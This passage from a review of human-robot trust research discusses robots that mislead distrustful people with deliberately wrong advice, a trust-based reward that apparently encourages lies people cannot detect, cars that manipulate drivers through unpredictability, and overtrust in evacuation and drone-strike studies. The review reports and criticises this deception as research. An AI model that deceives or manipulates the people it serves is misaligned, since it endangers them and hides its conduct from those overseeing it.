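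When trust is low, the simulated player tends to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. At a trust of 0.2 and a moderate level of risk, the player challenges 43% of the time when the robot recommends it and 57% of the time when the robot recommends against it. As in the reconnaissance mission, the robot's incentive to mislead comes from how the designers programmed the simulated person.

The researchers recorded 8,000 games in which the robot gave random advice, then used reinforcement learning to train three robots on those recordings. The robots differ in their rewards:

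- **Team performance** earns 0.1 points for each card the player sheds or the opponent picks up.
- **Global trust** earns the same points plus the estimated trust T, a number from 0 to 1.
- **ToP-ToM** earns the card points, and adds T only on one side of T = 0.5.

The fourth policy, used for comparison, gives random advice.

The condition in the last reward involves theory of mind. Because the robot knows what the opponent did, the researchers treat high trust in it as a true belief and low trust as a false belief. These labels fit trust in the robot's knowledge but not trust in its advice, because a player who distrusts a robot that regularly misleads them has a fairly accurate view of it.

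| Policy | Accuracy, trust below 0.5 | Accuracy, trust above 0.5 | Accuracy overall | Reversals, opponent cheating | Reversals, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | – | – |
| Team performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 3,484 | 454 |
| Global trust | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| ToP-ToM | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 192 | 1,468 |

Accuracy is how often the player makes the right decision about the opponent. A reversal happens when the robot gives wrong advice to a distrustful player, who then does the opposite and is right.

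### When does the trust term apply?

The paper's formula for the bonus conflicts with its explanation. The formula multiplies trust, T, by ⌈0.5 − T⌉, which is 0.5 − T rounded up to a whole number. This factor is 1 when trust is below 0.5 and 0 when it is above, so the robot earns the bonus only when trust is low. According to the explanation, trust counts only when it is above 0.5.

The results fit the formula better. At high trust, ToP-ToM's accuracy of 0.72 is close to that of the robot with no trust term, and the large sacrifice comes at low trust. The discussion of the results also describes the trust term as applying at low trust.

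Under that reading, however, the reward has a serious flaw. The robot earns a bonus of 0.49 when the player's trust is 0.49, but no bonus when it is 0.51. That loss is equivalent to nearly five cards, so the robot has an incentive to keep the player slightly distrustful.

Judging by the accuracy figures, this may have happened. If overall accuracy pools all rounds, the player's trust must have been below 0.5 in about 30% of them under the ToP-ToM policy, compared with roughly 12% under the global-trust policy and 11% with random advice. The paper reports no average trust for any policy, so readers can't check this directly. A bonus for increases in trust, or a penalty that shrinks to zero as trust approaches 0.5, would avoid the problem.

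### Lies that nobody can catch

In the card game, the player's trust in the robot changes only after a challenge, because only a challenge reveals the cards. If the opponent is cheating, a misleading robot says "don't challenge", but a distrustful player challenges anyway and sees that the advice was bad. If the opponent is honest, the robot says "challenge", but the player refuses, so the cards stay face down.

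The team-performance robot mostly told lies that the cards exposed. ToP-ToM told fewer than half as many lies in total, but 88% of them were of the hidden kind, compared with 12% for the team-performance robot. Its hidden lies were also more than three times as numerous, at 1,468 against 454. (These are counts and not rates, and the robots probably faced distrustful players in different numbers of rounds.)

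The researchers present this as a good balance, since the robot helps the team without damaging trust. It also shows the risk of rewarding trust as a stand-in for honesty. A robot can protect trust by telling the truth or by lying only where the person won't find out, and this reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### Can the deception be justified?

The case for bad advice starts from the goal the robot shares with the person, which is to finish the reconnaissance mission quickly without the person getting hurt. Suppose a building has a 90% chance of containing a threat, and trust is one third. An oppositional person who hears "wear gear" goes in unprotected two thirds of the time, for an average of about 60 points of injury. If the robot says "go without", the average falls to 30. It seems overly fussy to insist on the truth when a lie would halve the person's average injury.

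But the same lie is dangerous if the model is wrong. If a person ignores advice they distrust and would wear gear 60% of the time on their own judgement, honest advice leaves them with about 24 points of injury on average, and the lie raises this to 54. Even when the model is right, the remaining 30 points of injury come from the times the person decided to trust the robot.

The person also can't usefully agree to the arrangement, because someone who knew that the robot reverses its advice when trust is low could reverse it back, and the method would stop working. Unlike a warning or an explanation, the method depends on concealment.

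The deliberate failures of Chen and colleagues' simulated arm are easier to defend than the reconnaissance robot's bad advice because they move trust toward the arm's real ability. When the arm drops bottles on purpose, it misleads people about how well it handles bottles, but they correctly conclude that it would probably break the glass. The reconnaissance robot leads people to distrust a scan that is accurate.

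*Deception in HRI and its Implications* (Esposito, Rossi and Rossi) reviewed 16 experiments in which robots deceived participants. The effects ranged from eroding trust to improving engagement and performance, so discovering a deception doesn't always cause the collapse in trust that *ToP-ToM* predicts. The 2026 IEEE RO-MAN workshop *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI* argues for white lies and deliberate errors in therapy and teaching. Those settings differ a good deal from advice about armed threats, where a person who discovers one lie has to question every earlier recommendation.

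According to a commentary published by QUT, an Australian university, earlier studies found that people trust a robot less when they catch it lying. The commentary also describes a survey about a cleaning robot that hid its ability to record video, in which 80.1% of respondents also blamed the house owner or the programmer. Esposito and colleagues go further, arguing that a robot is only an instrument of deception and that its developers bear all the responsibility. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, worries that widespread deception by machines might weaken the trust people need to cooperate with each other. Short laboratory sessions can't do much to test this long-term effect.

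Mangalindan and colleagues' delivery experiment gives a small example of why designers are tempted to use dishonesty. After a failed delivery, denying responsibility was the best way to keep trust that was already high, and it did so with a probability of 0.88. Denial did nothing for people whose trust was low, while a detailed explanation restored their trust with a probability of 0.1. The researchers advise denying responsibility only when the denial is true.

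### Alternatives to misleading people

The simplest alternative is for the robot to stay silent when trust is low. According to the calculation above, this would beat manipulation in a mission of 15 sites. The robot could also report its estimate, such as "a 6% chance of a threat", without recommending anything. A contrary person can do the opposite of an instruction, but it's much less obvious how they would defy an estimate.

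If the table-clearing arm could speak, the equivalent would be saying "I may drop this" before reaching for the glass. A robot could also explain its reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, the model for the reconnaissance mission, in which a robot's explanations improved both trust and performance.

Designers could also penalise deception directly instead of rewarding trust. The reconnaissance robot already calculates which action is better, so a rule could forbid it to recommend the other one. If the robot could also stay silent, the rule would not leave the team worse off in the low-trust mission. It would also forbid the lies that ToP-ToM's reward encourages, because it applies to the advice whether or not the person finds out.

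A rule against false recommendations would not prevent all manipulation. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose. They propose judging such systems by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately, and they insist that simulated partners can't replace evidence from people. Neither Guo and colleagues' reconnaissance study nor *ToP-ToM* has that evidence, because both used formulas to simulate people. An experiment could start with a robot that people distrust but that gives only honest advice, and count how often they do the opposite of what they would have done alone.

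## Cars that merge repeatedly and shape what drivers believe

A robot can mislead people without giving any advice, because people draw conclusions from what it does. Suppose someone asks a robot for two plates and it comes back with one. They will probably conclude that it has trouble carrying two. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that a robot that accounts for this inference could bring one plate on purpose, so that the person fetches the other.

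In their paper, "trust" means the belief that the robot is straightforwardly pursuing its own objective and isn't acting for effect. This differs from confidence in the robot's ability, which trust can even lower. The more readily someone takes the single plate at face value, the less capable they will think the robot is.

### Four models of the same person

In Losey and Sadigh's game, the robot knows both its own objective and the person's, but the person has to infer the robot's objective from its actions. The robot's best action depends on how it models the person. A conservative robot acts as if the person already knew its objective, so it gains nothing by misleading them. An optimistic robot acts as if it could convince the person of any objective. Under a rational model, the robot expects the person to realise that it may be choosing actions to influence their beliefs. Under a trusting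 model, it expects the person to learn from its actions while assuming that it behaves like the conservative robot.

The plate example has two rounds, and in each round either the robot or the person can carry up to two plates. Both earn a point for every plate on the table at the end. Carrying u plates in a round subtracts θu² points, where θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. A second plate adds one point and subtracts an extra 3θ, so a straightforward robot carries two whenever its θ is below a third. If it carries only one, a trusting person concludes that its θ is above a third and takes over.

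The table shows what happens when the person starts out fairly sure that carrying costs the robot little.

| Robot's model | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

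By exploiting the person's trust, the robot gains 0.4 points over the conservative robot, but the person loses 2 and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. A rational person avoids being fooled here only because of their prior beliefs. If they had no idea how heavily the robot was penalized for carrying plates, the same trick would work on them too.

Losey and Sadigh then had 10 people use a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart while a robot also pushed the cart. One version of the robot always helped. The other, inspired by the trusting model, unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. People spent more of the time steering with the second robot (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. Their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the first robot and 3.45 for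 the second, yet they felt they understood both about equally well.

The extra steering is weak evidence that the robot changed anyone's beliefs, because a falling pendulum needs more steering whatever the person thinks of the robot. The survey is better evidence, but people were partly right that the robot's objective differed from theirs, since its designers also rewarded it for getting them involved.

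### What drivers learn about a car

A trick that works once may stop working after people have seen it a few times. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested a self-driving car that plans as if it moves first and the other driver then responds as well as they can. They rewarded the car for slowing the other driver down, which it did by pulling in front. Forty-five people chose their responses online and 10 drove in a simulator, each for 36 encounters. At first people tended to yield, but by the end they passed the car more often or got further along the road. The simulator drivers had already practised to an expert level, so they were probably learning about the car and not just how to drive.

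The researchers' remedy was to make the robot harder to predict. In a second experiment, 11 people repeatedly crossed the path of a drone. One version always backed off when the person came within a fixed distance, while the other switched at random between backing off early and late. Over 25 encounters, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing.

In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 20 people drive alongside three versions of a car, 60 times each. The car kept its influence when its planner modelled how each driver was adapting, but not when it just added random noise to its movements. However, drivers found the car that modelled their adaptation the hardest to predict.

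A car that always defers has the opposite problem. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 50 people who met simulated cars at a junction. By the trial counts, the person went first in 76% of encounters with a car that always yielded, 58% with one that responded to them, and 5% with one that never yielded. These figures partly reflect how the researchers programmed the cars, and they don't show whether drivers became bolder with practice.

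Evidence from real traffic suggests that drivers may take advantage of autonomous cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo robotaxi with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car, and a difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

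But drivers may have learned, correctly, that a Waymo brakes smoothly. Gaps under five metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%. In 91.4% of the Waymo cases, the car cutting in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment. Each recording lasts about nine seconds, too short to show anyone learning.

Waymo has moved away from making its cars always defer. In the Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a senior director at the company says that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo has been making its cars "confidently assertive".

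### How BAIT tracks a driver

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, look for a compromise between a car that drivers exploit and one that unsettles them. Their controller, BAIT, handles repeated merges into a lane where a person is driving. It estimates two hidden quantities:

- φ is how defensive the driver thinks the car is, from 0 (it will push in) to 1 (it will give way). This changes slowly, over many encounters.
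- z is how the driver currently weighs making progress against avoiding a collision. This can change within seconds.

φ affects the driver's actions only through z. Someone who thinks the car is a pushover will tend to put progress first, but might still brake because of something else on the road. One cautious moment therefore says little about φ.

BAIT estimates both with a particle filter, the method Mangalindan and Srivastava used to track trust in the object-collecting robot. The filter holds 20 guesses about φ, each with 50 guesses about z. At every step, the guesses about φ drift slightly, and each guess about z moves toward the priorities that its φ would lead to. The filter reweights the guesses about z by how well they explain the driver's last five actions. It reweights the guesses about φ using the geometry of the merge as well, such as the gap between the cars and how fast it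 is closing. This assumes that a driver who sees the car push in will expect it to push in again.

The car's behavior moves the running estimate quickly. If the estimate starts at 0.8 and the car then behaves wholly assertively, the estimate falls by a quarter at each step, to 0.60, then 0.45, then 0.34.

The planner samples 100 possible manoeuvres and rejects any that risk a collision or a failed merge beyond a set limit. Among the rest, it looks for a low value of

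β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

where β runs from 0 (only trust matters) to 1 (only influence matters). Both costs depend on φ and on the entropy H, which is 1 when the driver has no idea whether the car will yield and 0 when they are certain:

influence cost = 0.8(1 − H)² + 0.2φ²

trust cost = 0.9H² + 0.1(1 − φ)²

So the car influences drivers by being unpredictable and builds trust by being predictable. Mun and colleagues test only β = 0, β = 1 and an adaptive version that can switch between the two from one merge to the next. The adaptive version switches to influence when fewer than 60% of its last five merges have succeeded or when φ rises above 0.7.

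### Simulated drivers, real drivers and real cars

Mun and colleagues mainly measure how far the other driver gets along the lane, because a driver who yields covers less distance. They don't give a percentage of successful merges. In 30 simulated runs of 20 merges each, drivers covered 22% less distance with the influence version than with the trust version. The adaptive version fell in between.

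Thirty people then drove in the simulator, meeting each version 20 times. The ratings are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Trust version | Influence version | Adaptive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trusted this AV to behave safely" | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Comfort | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Could anticipate the car | 6 | – | 4 |

People got further with the trust version, and further still as they learned that it would give way. The adaptive version held them back significantly more than the trust version did, and about as much as the influence version (p = 0.811). Drivers also trusted it significantly more than the influence version (p = 0.0128). The adaptive car seems to have kept most of its influence while being pleasant some of the time. But its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale, so the typical driver didn't trust it much.

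Mun and colleagues finally ran the adaptive version on a small electric vehicle that merged ahead of a human-driven one. Over 10 merges, it consistently got the driver to yield. The test showed that the method runs fast enough for a real car. They tested no other version on the road and collected no trust ratings there.

### Is a predictable car a trusted one?

BAIT has no variable for trust. φ is a second-order belief, since it concerns what the driver thinks the car will do, but Lee and See's definition also requires an expectation that the car will help the driver achieve their goals. Putting three beliefs into the cost formulas shows how much this matters:

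| What the driver believes | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly yield | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| It could go either way | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly push in | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A driver who is sure that the car will always cut them off counts as trusting it almost completely, though this certainty is closer to resignation than to trust.

The ratings don't show whether people valued the trust version for its predictability. It was easier to anticipate, but people may have liked it because it also let them through. Testing a car that is predictable but assertive would separate the two explanations. Mun and colleagues built one but tried it only on simulated drivers, who got as far as they did with the trust version. They conclude that predictability determines a car's influence, whatever the driver believes the car will do.

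However, they had programmed the simulated drivers to turn aggressive when they stayed fairly certain what the car would do and cautious when they were unsure, which largely explains the result. Real drivers rarely got ahead of Broaddus and colleagues' never-yielding car, no matter how predictable it was. Uncertainty also doesn't always make people cautious. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some drivers who found automated cars aggressive or hard to read sped up or overtook them.

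Trust can enter a planner more directly. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, define it as the weight a driver gives to a car's signal. Their car nudges forward at a junction to suggest that it is about to go. With trust θ, the driver's new belief is

(1 − θ) × old belief + θ × belief after taking the signal fully into account

In the simulation, the driver starts out believing there is a 20% chance that the car will go, and waits only if that rises to 40%. The car always nudges when it means to go, and about 22% of the time when it means to wait. A driver who took the nudge fully into account would put the chance at 53%. At a trust of 0.6, the driver's belief is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 53%, or 40%, which is just high enough for the driver to wait.

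When trust is below 0.25, no signal would work and the car should yield. A car that wrongly assumed full trust nudged too little and crashed in 20% of encounters. One that never signalled avoided crashes but got stuck whenever it met a human driver.

This approach models trust more fully and shows the harm that misjudging trust can cause. The car also announces its signalling rule in advance, including that it may bluff, which partly answers the objection to manipulation discussed with the reconnaissance robot. But Peng and colleagues assume that the car knows the driver's trust and that this trust never changes, and they tested the method only in simulation.

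### When both sides want the same thing

In a merge, one driver's gain is usually the other's loss. BAIT models the trust of a person outside the car, who is being asked to give up room. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, the person rides in the car and wants it to succeed. If the car were unpredictable, that person would only take over more often. The robot arm and its partner also share a score, and if the arm reached for the wine glass unpredictably, the partner would have to watch it all the time.

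Sagheb and colleagues' 2025 framework allows for shared rewards. In one test, a robot arm earned points for reaching for the same object as its partner. The framework succeeded more often than an older method, but the partners were simulated.

Another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations suggests when influence might help a team. A person and a robot push a table to a goal, and the robot first pulls it the wrong way to show that its objective penalizes effort. The person takes over, and both end up better off than with the conservative robot. The person had greatly underestimated the penalty at first, so the pull moved their belief toward the truth, whereas the single plate moved it away. If the simulated person didn't learn from the pull, the robot could end up worse off than if it had just pushed.

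Deferring also burdens different people in the two cases. A car that always yields makes its own passengers wait and lets the other driver get ahead, so that driver has a reason to keep refusing it room. The object-collecting robot's supervisor has to do the work if the robot always asks for help, and so has good reason to want it to try for itself.

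## People who follow a faulty robot in an emergency

People leaving a burning building usually decide only once whether to follow a robot, so they have less chance to learn how it behaves and adjust than a driver who meets the same car 20 times. Experiments suggest that the robot's earlier mistakes may hardly affect that decision.

### The guide robot and the staged fire

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead volunteers to a meeting room and then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the volunteers were mostly college students who didn't know what the experiment was about. The experimenters asked them to follow a brightly coloured robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. A hidden researcher controlled the robot.

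In the main experiment, the robot drove straight to the meeting room for 13 of the 26 participants. For the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Participants then closed the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the researchers pumped artificial smoke into the hallway, which set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was lit with red lights and pointing its arms toward an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot, although the doorway they had come in by was marked with exit signs.

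The researchers then looked for a failure bad enough to deter people from following the robot. Wagner's *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* lists three further conditions: a broken robot, an immobilised robot (five people) and a robot that gave incorrect guidance (six people). In some sessions, the robot stopped moving and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In the incorrect-guidance condition, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit.

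Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed, the rest of the breakdown can be worked out:

| | People | Followed | Waited with robot | Took marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong room and circles earlier | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
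| Three follow-up conditions | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |

At least four of the six people sent toward the dark room followed the robot or stayed with it instead of going back the way they had come.

The published totals differ slightly. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, report that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, while Robinette's count implies 26. Ubergizmo (2016), a technology news site, reports that the main experiment began with 30 people. The researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons, and two others ignored the alarm and never left the room. So "all 26" seems to mean everyone who came out and met the robot.

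None of this changes the main result much, but the group was small, and 13 out of 13 is still compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

### Was it trust?

The researchers had expected the opposite result because of their earlier experiments, in which people steered through virtual mazes with a robot guide. When the maze was presented as an emergency, a single failure cut the share of people who chose to follow the robot again by 50%, and their reported trust fell about as much. If the true rate in the physical experiment had been 50%, the chance of all 13 people following would have been about 1 in 8,000, which suggests that something about the real building made a difference.

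The obvious explanation is that participants trusted the robot, and 81% said that following it meant they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this afterwards from their own actions. Participants might also have trusted the robot to know the exits even though it was bad at finding meeting rooms. Most noticed its earlier mistake but may not have thought it relevant.

Participants could also have followed the robot out of deference to the experimenters, who had told them to follow it a few minutes earlier and had not withdrawn the instruction. Wagner and colleagues describe another experiment that avoids this problem, in which a robot asked people outside a locked university residence to let it in, without them knowing they were in an experiment. About 80% of individuals let the robot in when it was disguised as a food delivery robot, but only 3 of 16 did so without the disguise.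 Of the 15 participants who thought it might be carrying a bomb, 13 were in cases where it still got in. People can evidently go along with a robot without an experimenter's encouragement, though they are much more likely to when it has a plausible excuse.

Time pressure may have narrowed what people noticed. Few participants saw the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. Wagner and colleagues define trust as a belief that someone will reduce a risk one has chosen to take, so a person who sees only one way out isn't trusting the robot by that definition, because they haven't chosen the risk. Georgia Tech's account suggests that the robot became an authority figure under pressure. This is a different explanation, because people can obey an authority even when they see an alternative.

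Some participants didn't believe in the danger, giving the emergency low scores for realism, and several dismissed the smoke as part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but didn't feel they were in immediate danger. Wagner and colleagues point out that people followed the robot whether or not they found the scene realistic. Disbelief could still explain why some of them followed, because when everyone behaves the same way, the results can't show whether belief made a difference.

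It's also debatable whether following the robot was a mistake in the main experiment. The robot pointed to a real exit, and the way back led through a smoky hallway. Evacuees tend to leave through the door they entered, which can cause deadly crowding, so one purpose of a guide robot is to direct them to another exit. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people faced it.

### Later evacuations

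*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger physical experiment with 112 people, who took part alone or in groups. The researchers set off a smoke alarm during what participants thought was a different study, and a robot then offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. The researchers report that 95.28% followed. No whole number out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so the count probably leaves out a few people.

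This supports the finding that people readily follow a robot in a staged evacuation. But the abstract mentions no earlier mistakes by the robot, so it isn't a replication of the more surprising finding that mistakes made no difference.

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) lists other questions that *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* left open, about people's prior attitudes to automation, the cause of the emergency and how human the robot looks. Virtual reality makes it easier to vary these factors and to simulate dangers that ethics boards would not allow in a physical experiment.

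*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual experiment that addresses several of the objections above. The robot first encourages participants to wander through a campus building without its guidance and tells them that any visible exit will work. In a second building, it makes two obvious navigation errors. Then a gunman attacks. The robot tells participants to hide when they could escape, then tries to lead them past nearby exits to a distant one close to the shooter. In a control condition, the robot announces the emergency and switches itself off, which shows what people do without advice.

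The paper describes the design but gives no following rates. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of Holbrook's laboratory, reports that more than half of the participants in one of the lab's virtual-reality studies delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay, and that people followed humanlike robots significantly more than mechanical-looking ones. The participants knew that nobody could actually shoot them. If the freedom to explore worked as intended, they also knew they had a choice, so not seeing an alternative can't fully explain why they delayed.

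Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, argues that researchers can't assume laboratory results will carry over to real emergencies, and that simulations need support from experiments with real robots in real buildings. Even those experiments don't put participants in real danger. Real fear might make people more obedient or make them look harder for the way out.

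### Changing a decision to kill

People can also over-rely on a robot when there is no fire or time pressure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify targets in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

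In the first experiment, 135 participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and went against their original judgement in 61.9% of decisions about firing. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed.

These figures also show that people kept some sense of when they were wrong, rather than simply obeying the robot. If they were right 72.1% of the time before the disagreements, reversing right and wrong answers equally often would have lowered their accuracy to about 46%. To end up at 53.8%, they must have reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their correct ones, even though the robot disagreed at random.

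People who changed their answer to the robot's had started with an average confidence of 48.9 out of 100, compared with 66.0 for people who kept their own answer. The first group's confidence was almost the same after the change, at 48.4, so they relied on the robot without becoming surer that it was right.

Whether this counts as overtrust depends on whether reliance is judged by the robot's real ability or by what participants knew. The robot's opinion was worthless, so any reliance on it was overtrust by the first standard. But participants never learned whether an answer was correct, and the robot had told them that it was programmed to process imagery but could make mistakes. Someone who has half forgotten a picture and assumes that an image-processing machine is right more than 72% of the time has a sensible reason to switch to its answer.

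Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their answers more often, which Holbrook and colleagues take as evidence that trust in its competence influenced them, and not just deference. However, they collected the ratings after the task. Someone who has just changed six answers to follow a robot has a motive to judge it intelligent, much as the evacuees may have inferred their trust from their own behaviour.

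Whether the robot was physically present or projected on a screen made no difference to people's decisions. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one, and they again reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed with them.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military decision-making, found much more resistance. Participants who received ethical advice from a robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following the advice blindly. People may well trust a machine's moral judgement less than its vision. But the finding relies on participants' written reasons, and few people would describe themselves as following advice blindly.

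### A fatal crash on Autopilot

People have also died after relying too much on automation. In May 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck that was crossing the road near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the probable cause was that the truck driver failed to yield and the Tesla driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation. The Board added that the car's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods.

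The evacuees over-relied on a robot they had just seen fail, while a driver typically stops watching because the car has coped so far. *The Development of Overtrust* studied the second kind of over-reliance with an imaginary robot that feeds a cat while its owner is on holiday. After several successful feedings, participants could phone home to check on it, but the call meant missing a jungle trip. Counting a skipped call as overtrust, as the study did, is a little harsh, because skipping one check of a reliable machine can be reasonable. But as with the driver, each uneventful day makes checking look like a waste of time.

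### What a trust-estimating robot would get wrong

An estimator that works from successes and failures should be able to account for the driver's trust, since a long run of successes raises its estimate, but it would underestimate how many evacuees follow the robot. With the illustrative numbers from the drone case, a person's trust starts at 0.67 and drops to 0.50 after one failure, or to 0.33 if the wrong room and the two circles count as three failures. A robot that treats trust as the probability of being followed would then predict that between a third and a half of people would follow it, but all 13 evacuees did.

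An estimator that works from behaviour would make the opposite mistake, inferring high trust whenever a person follows the robot. In these experiments, people followed when they were unsure, when they hadn't noticed the exit, and perhaps when they were just doing as they were told. In one of the virtual mazes, where a small bonus was at stake, people reported losing trust in the robot, but many kept using it because they thought a bad guide was better than none. If nearly everyone follows regardless of how much they trust the robot, following is almost no evidence about trust.

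When a robot decides whether to direct people, how many are likely to follow matters more than the attitude behind their reliance. If the robot underestimates that number, its bad advice will seem less harmful than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's route is safe 60% of the time and that people who read the exit signs get out safely 90% of the time. If the robot expects a third of people to follow, it calculates that pointing the way will lower the group's average chance of safety from 90% to 80%. If 95% actually follow, the average falls to about 62%.

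A guide robot should therefore assume that people will follow it in an emergency, and decide whether to give directions based mainly on how sure it is of the route. Its estimate of their trust can still help in calmer moments, when people have time to act on their doubts. The simulated table-clearing arm dropped bottles to lower people's trust, but a failure like this may also lower trust without making people rely on the robot less.

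### Warn, slow down, ask for confirmation or hand over

General warnings have done little to stop people from following a faulty robot. An experimenter told some of the evacuees that the robot had broken down, but at most three of the 16 people in the follow-ups took the marked exit. The robot in the drone task said it could make mistakes and stressed that the decision was the participant's, but participants still usually deferred to it.

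In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way while a crowd went another. Explanations made people more likely to follow the robot. A robot that explains its doubts at length to make people cautious might therefore sound competent and gain followers instead.

To be effective, a warning probably has to be about the direction the robot is giving at that moment. Georgia Tech reports that participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. In the virtual office experiments that Wagner summarises, the timing of an apology or a promise affected whether people followed the robot again, so a warning given minutes before the decision may also come too early to work. A robot could say "I can't see an exit in that room", which would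 at least give people a reason to look elsewhere, but none of these experiments tested such a warning.

Slowing down has less evidence behind it. When trust falls, Xu's drone slows to invite the person to take over, and a car could do the same when a driver stops watching. In a fire, every second of delay adds danger, and the person may just follow the robot more slowly.

Asking for confirmation is less safe than it sounds. In Holbrook and colleagues' study, participants gave an answer before they heard from the robot, gave a second answer afterwards, and then made a separate decision about the missile. Most confirmation screens provide fewer checks than that, yet participants still went against their first judgement in most cases where the robot disagreed. The crash investigation shows another weakness. The Tesla's system used the force on the steering wheel as one measure of whether the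 driver was engaged, and the Safety Board found this a poor substitute for measuring attention because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

A better request, though also untested, would direct the person to evidence that doesn't come from the robot. Asking "Is there an exit sign behind you?" would have drawn the evacuees' attention to a sign most of them had missed. It would also help people who follow the robot because they see no alternative, whatever they think of it.

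Handing control to a person works only if that person is able to take it. In *Nudging or Waiting?* (Hu, Ryu and colleagues, 2023), 20 people had three minutes to escape from a smoky virtual school while collecting items for a bonus. One robot kept moving toward the exit and came back if it lost sight of the person. The other stayed nearby, displayed the way out and waited for the person to start the evacuation. On the first attempt, people evacuated less efficiently and had a higher mental load with the waiting robot. By the second attempt, when they knew what to expect, they did about as well with either robot and liked the waiting one as much as the other or slightly more.

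Both of those robots had the correct route, so the experiment measures what a person loses when a good guide defers. If the guide were faulty, people could easily do better when it defers, and the control condition in the active-shooter simulation, where the robot switches itself off, would be a good test of this. A driver who hasn't looked at the road for several minutes is worse off than either group of evacuees, because a car that suddenly hands over control leaves them with a problem they know nothing about.

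A robot could also hand over control to someone outside the building. Wagner imagines an emergency operator taking control of a robot at the scene to gather information for firefighters. The same link would let the operator check the route before anyone followed it. The operator would need their own floor plan or camera view, since someone who sees only the robot's recommendation may well approve it for the same reasons the evacuees followed it.

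## People who stop relying on a capable robot after errors

In the virtual mazes, many people stopped following the robot after one mistake, whereas the evacuees in the staged fire kept following a robot that had just made one. Stopping is undertrust if the robot is capable, and designers have tried to reverse it with apologies, explanations and visible corrections.

### Three failures and three reactions

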